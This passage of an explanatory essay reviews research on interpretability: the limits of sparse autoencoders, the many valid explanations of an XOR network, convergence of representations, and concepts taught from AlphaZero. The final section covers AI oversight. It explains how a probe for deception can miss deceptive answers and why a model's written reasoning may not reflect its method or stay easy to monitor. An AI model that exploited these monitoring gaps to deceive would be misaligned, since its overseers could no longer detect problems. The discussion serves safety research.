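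A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them. Each latent has a direction, as A, B and C do above. In the standard version, training reduces

(error in the rebuilt activation)² + λ × (sum of the latents' values),

where λ sets the penalty for using latents. Researchers then examine the text that makes a latent active and give it a name, or have a language model name it.

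The investigator no longer names the concepts in advance, but still chooses λ and the number of latents (the dictionary size). In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain how these choices can shape the result. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes separately. An autoencoder with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. With nine latents, it can have one for each combination of colour and shape, and use only one at a time.

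The penalty for a blue square is lower with one combined latent than with separate latents for blue and square. Suppose the direction for blue is (1, 0) and the direction for square is (0, 1), so that a blue square is (1, 1). Separate latents each need a value of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single "blue square" latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) needs a value of about 1.41, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activation exactly. The autoencoder would therefore learn a "blue square" feature, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

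### Different dictionaries for the same network

Researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find canonical features, meaning a unique, complete list of features that can't be split into smaller ones. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, whose dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents.

Researchers moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Adding a latent should reduce the error in the rebuilt activations if it carried information the smaller autoencoder lacked, and increase the error if it duplicated information already there, because that information would count twice. They found both kinds, so the smaller autoencoders were incomplete. For example, a latent that responded to the phrase "make sure" in the autoencoder with 1,536 latents had no counterpart in the one with 768.

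To test whether the larger dictionaries contained indivisible features, they trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents. It rebuilt each direction from an average of about four simpler ones. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, along with more superficial ones such as words that start with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

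This doesn't show that GPT-2 lacks a concept of Einstein. The second autoencoder explained only about 55% of the variation in the directions, and it had its own dictionary size and sparsity setting, so its parts are no more canonical than the latents it decomposed. The results do undermine the hope that a large enough dictionary would produce a canonical set of latents. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task, although they studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders.

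The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on chance, even when every setting is fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network and text, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents as closely as possible and counted a feature as shared if the two versions were similar enough. The two autoencoders shared only 30% of their features for Llama 3 8B (with 131,000 latents) and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M.

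The network was the same each time, so the differences must come from the tool. The network may have a huge number of real features, with each autoencoder finding only some of them. Many of the unshared latents did have clear meanings, which fits this explanation. But if it is right, the share of latents found by only one autoencoder should fall as more autoencoders are compared. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight, and this share was falling slowly.

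Agreement also depended on how the autoencoders were designed and trained. An older type, trained with the penalty above, gave more stable results than the newer TopK type, in which the investigator fixes how many latents can be active. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Features that appeared in many autoencoders were easier to interpret on average. Repeating an analysis is therefore a useful check, but a feature that fails to reappear may still be real.

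### Meaningful-looking features in untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any concepts found in it must come from somewhere else. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with randomised weights.

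A language model was prompted to describe what each latent responded to, then prompted again to use the description to judge whether the right words were marked in a passage. In many settings, especially with larger models, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. This is close to what the Dreyfus brothers would have predicted, since investigators found plausible names for features that no one had trained the network to have.

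The features differed, however. In the random networks, latents tended to respond to one token or a few. Such latents are easy to describe, and a random network can produce them because a given word always enters the network as the same list of numbers. When the researchers replaced those lists with fresh noise at every occurrence of a word, the scores fell to about chance. In the trained networks, but not the random ones, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract features. A better measure can therefore detect some of what training adds.

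Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, some common and some rare, and gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the features the autoencoders found were among the most common ones.

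### Thousands of explanations of XOR

Besides searching for features, investigators can explain a network by looking for an algorithm, as Nanda and colleagues did with clock arithmetic. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests would lead to a single explanation. They used XOR and a network small enough to check exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units each.

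First they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly. They then searched for logical operations, such as "or" or "and not", that matched the activations of each unit in a circuit. On average, each circuit could be read in about 536 ways consistent with its activations, which made more than 45,000 explanations for one tiny network.

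They also worked in the other direction, starting with two formulas for XOR. For each formula, they looked for units that could represent its intermediate steps, then changed those units to see whether the output changed as the formula required. Both formulas passed this test perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways. Someone built the XOR network in the opening section to have one natural reading, but no one does this for a trained network.

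Some of these many explanations come from the test, which a part of a network can pass by computing XOR on its own, even if it isn't the part that computes XOR in the complete network. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, under which an explanation must account for every internal state or justify leaving it out, much like the complete redescription that Chalmers's criterion requires. The task was also very simple, with only four clean inputs to explain. Networks that had to learn several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, although larger networks had more. Nobody has shown that the problem disappears in language models, and it isn't possible to search one exhaustively to find out.

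### Changing the network to test the description

Researchers can best answer the charge that they are merely labelling by intervening on the network. If changing a supposed feature changes the network's behaviour as predicted, the feature helps cause that behaviour. Griffiths and colleagues point out that such interventions are impractical in humans, so in this respect researchers can test claims about a network's concepts more directly than claims about a person's. The evidence for variables in Llama came from such interventions.

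Interventions rule out many false descriptions, but the XOR experiments show that they can fail to rule out a great many others. Korznikov and colleagues found a related problem with autoencoders. In one standard test, researchers edit a language model's representation of Paris so that the model places the city in Japan but still says that people there speak French. Autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting values did as well on this test as fully trained ones (0.73 against 0.72).

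That result is less damaging to autoencoders than it sounds, because "close" allowed each direction to turn by up to about 37°, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the scores fell to around 0.6. Training the directions did help, then, but less than we'd expect if successful editing depended on finding the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of autoencoders.

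Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatist view, on which an explanation doesn't have to be the only correct one as long as it helps people predict and control the network. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, an engineer who wants to remove a fault from a network may not care whether "blue square" is one feature or two.

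The reply works well for engineering, but accepting it means giving up the claim that investigators have found *the* network's concepts. Usefulness also depends on the task. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which autoencoders performed poorly in practical applications, so researchers can't assume that features are useful just because they look meaningful.

### Whether networks converge

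If many networks independently developed the same internal organisation, it would be hard to dismiss that organisation as an accident of training or a habit of one investigator. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows of real things. Images and sentences are similarly partial records of the same world.

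Huh and colleagues used a measure that doesn't require anyone to name features. For each picture in a captioned set, they found its neighbours, the other pictures that a vision model represents most similarly. They did the same for the captions in a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. More capable language models tended to agree more with vision models. But the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference. Critics object that some similarity measures rise as networks get larger, even if the networks haven't learned the same things.

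The networks may also not be independent. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and decided what was worth recording, and developers use similar architectures and training methods. Two networks could develop similar features because both learned human categories. Convergence would then be evidence that an investigator hadn't imposed the features on a particular network, but it wouldn't show that the features arose independently of people.

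### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a better place to look for concepts that people lack, because it learned chess without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such concepts and teach them to some of the world's best players (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023).

The researchers defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task, and looked for it as a direction in the network's activations. They were especially interested in concepts behind plans that take several moves to carry out. AlphaZero's search considers many continuations, so they could compare the line it selected with worse ones and look for the direction that distinguished them using the fewest network units.

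Each candidate then had to pass two tests:

- **Novelty:** the direction had to contain information found in the network's representations of AlphaZero's games but not in its representations of human games.
- **Teachability:** examples of the concept had to help another AI system, which did not already have it, to choose the right moves.

The researchers turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters, including former world champions. The players tried to find the best moves, studied AlphaZero's choices in positions that illustrated the same concept, then tried new positions. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying the examples. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with the rook and continue attacking on the kingside. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board.

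The sample was only four players, and some of their gain could come from practice with AlphaZero's style in general. A comparison with players who had studied equally good moves with no idea in common would help separate that effect from learning the specific ideas. Still, this is stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the researchers did not start with a list of ideas to look for and the players had to apply what they learned to positions they hadn't seen.

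The investigators' choices affected what they could find. They assumed that a concept is a direction, and their teachability test removed ideas that another system couldn't learn from examples. The study therefore supports the claim that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar knowledge, but it doesn't show how much. Many of the concepts combined familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles, so a network can find new uses for concepts people already have, as well as new concepts.

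### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples and had no word for what the examples had in common. In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, who also worked on the chess study, argue that people will need new words to understand AI. They suggest that existing words lead investigators to look for human concepts in a system that may divide things up differently. A good new word would be specific enough to be precise and general enough to reuse.

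In one experiment, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary. Training adjusted only the list of numbers that represented each new word. One new word, placed in a prompt, made the model write longer answers, and another made its answers more varied. People already understood both ideas, so the experiment shows that a model can be taught a new word for a human concept. It is harder to give people a usable word for an unfamiliar machine concept.

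The Dreyfus brothers also considered giving invented names to sets of patterns, and thought this would explain very little. A new word explains more if people who learn it can predict when the feature will be active or what the network will do. The chess study came close to meeting this standard without using words.

### What human concepts can miss

These doubts matter for checking that an AI system is safe. Paulo and Belrose describe a hope that autoencoders could list every feature in a model, so that researchers could verify claims such as "a model will never lie". The experiments with different dictionary sizes and random seeds give little reason to think we have the complete list this would require. Rare features are a particular worry, because they were the ones autoencoders missed in the tests on artificial data, and a model might use a dangerous feature only in rare situations.

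Probes have a different weakness. Suppose overseers train one to detect deception, using statements they have labelled as honest or dishonest. The model might instead distinguish claims its graders can check from claims they can't. These two distinctions could match closely in the labelled examples but diverge later, like the coin and the right-hand wall in CoinRun. The probe would then miss some deceptive answers and raise false alarms about honest ones. An alarm gives overseers a good reason to look more closely, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

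Overseers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which is at least in human language. But Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 shows that a model's words may not describe its method. In September 2026, OpenAI also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.
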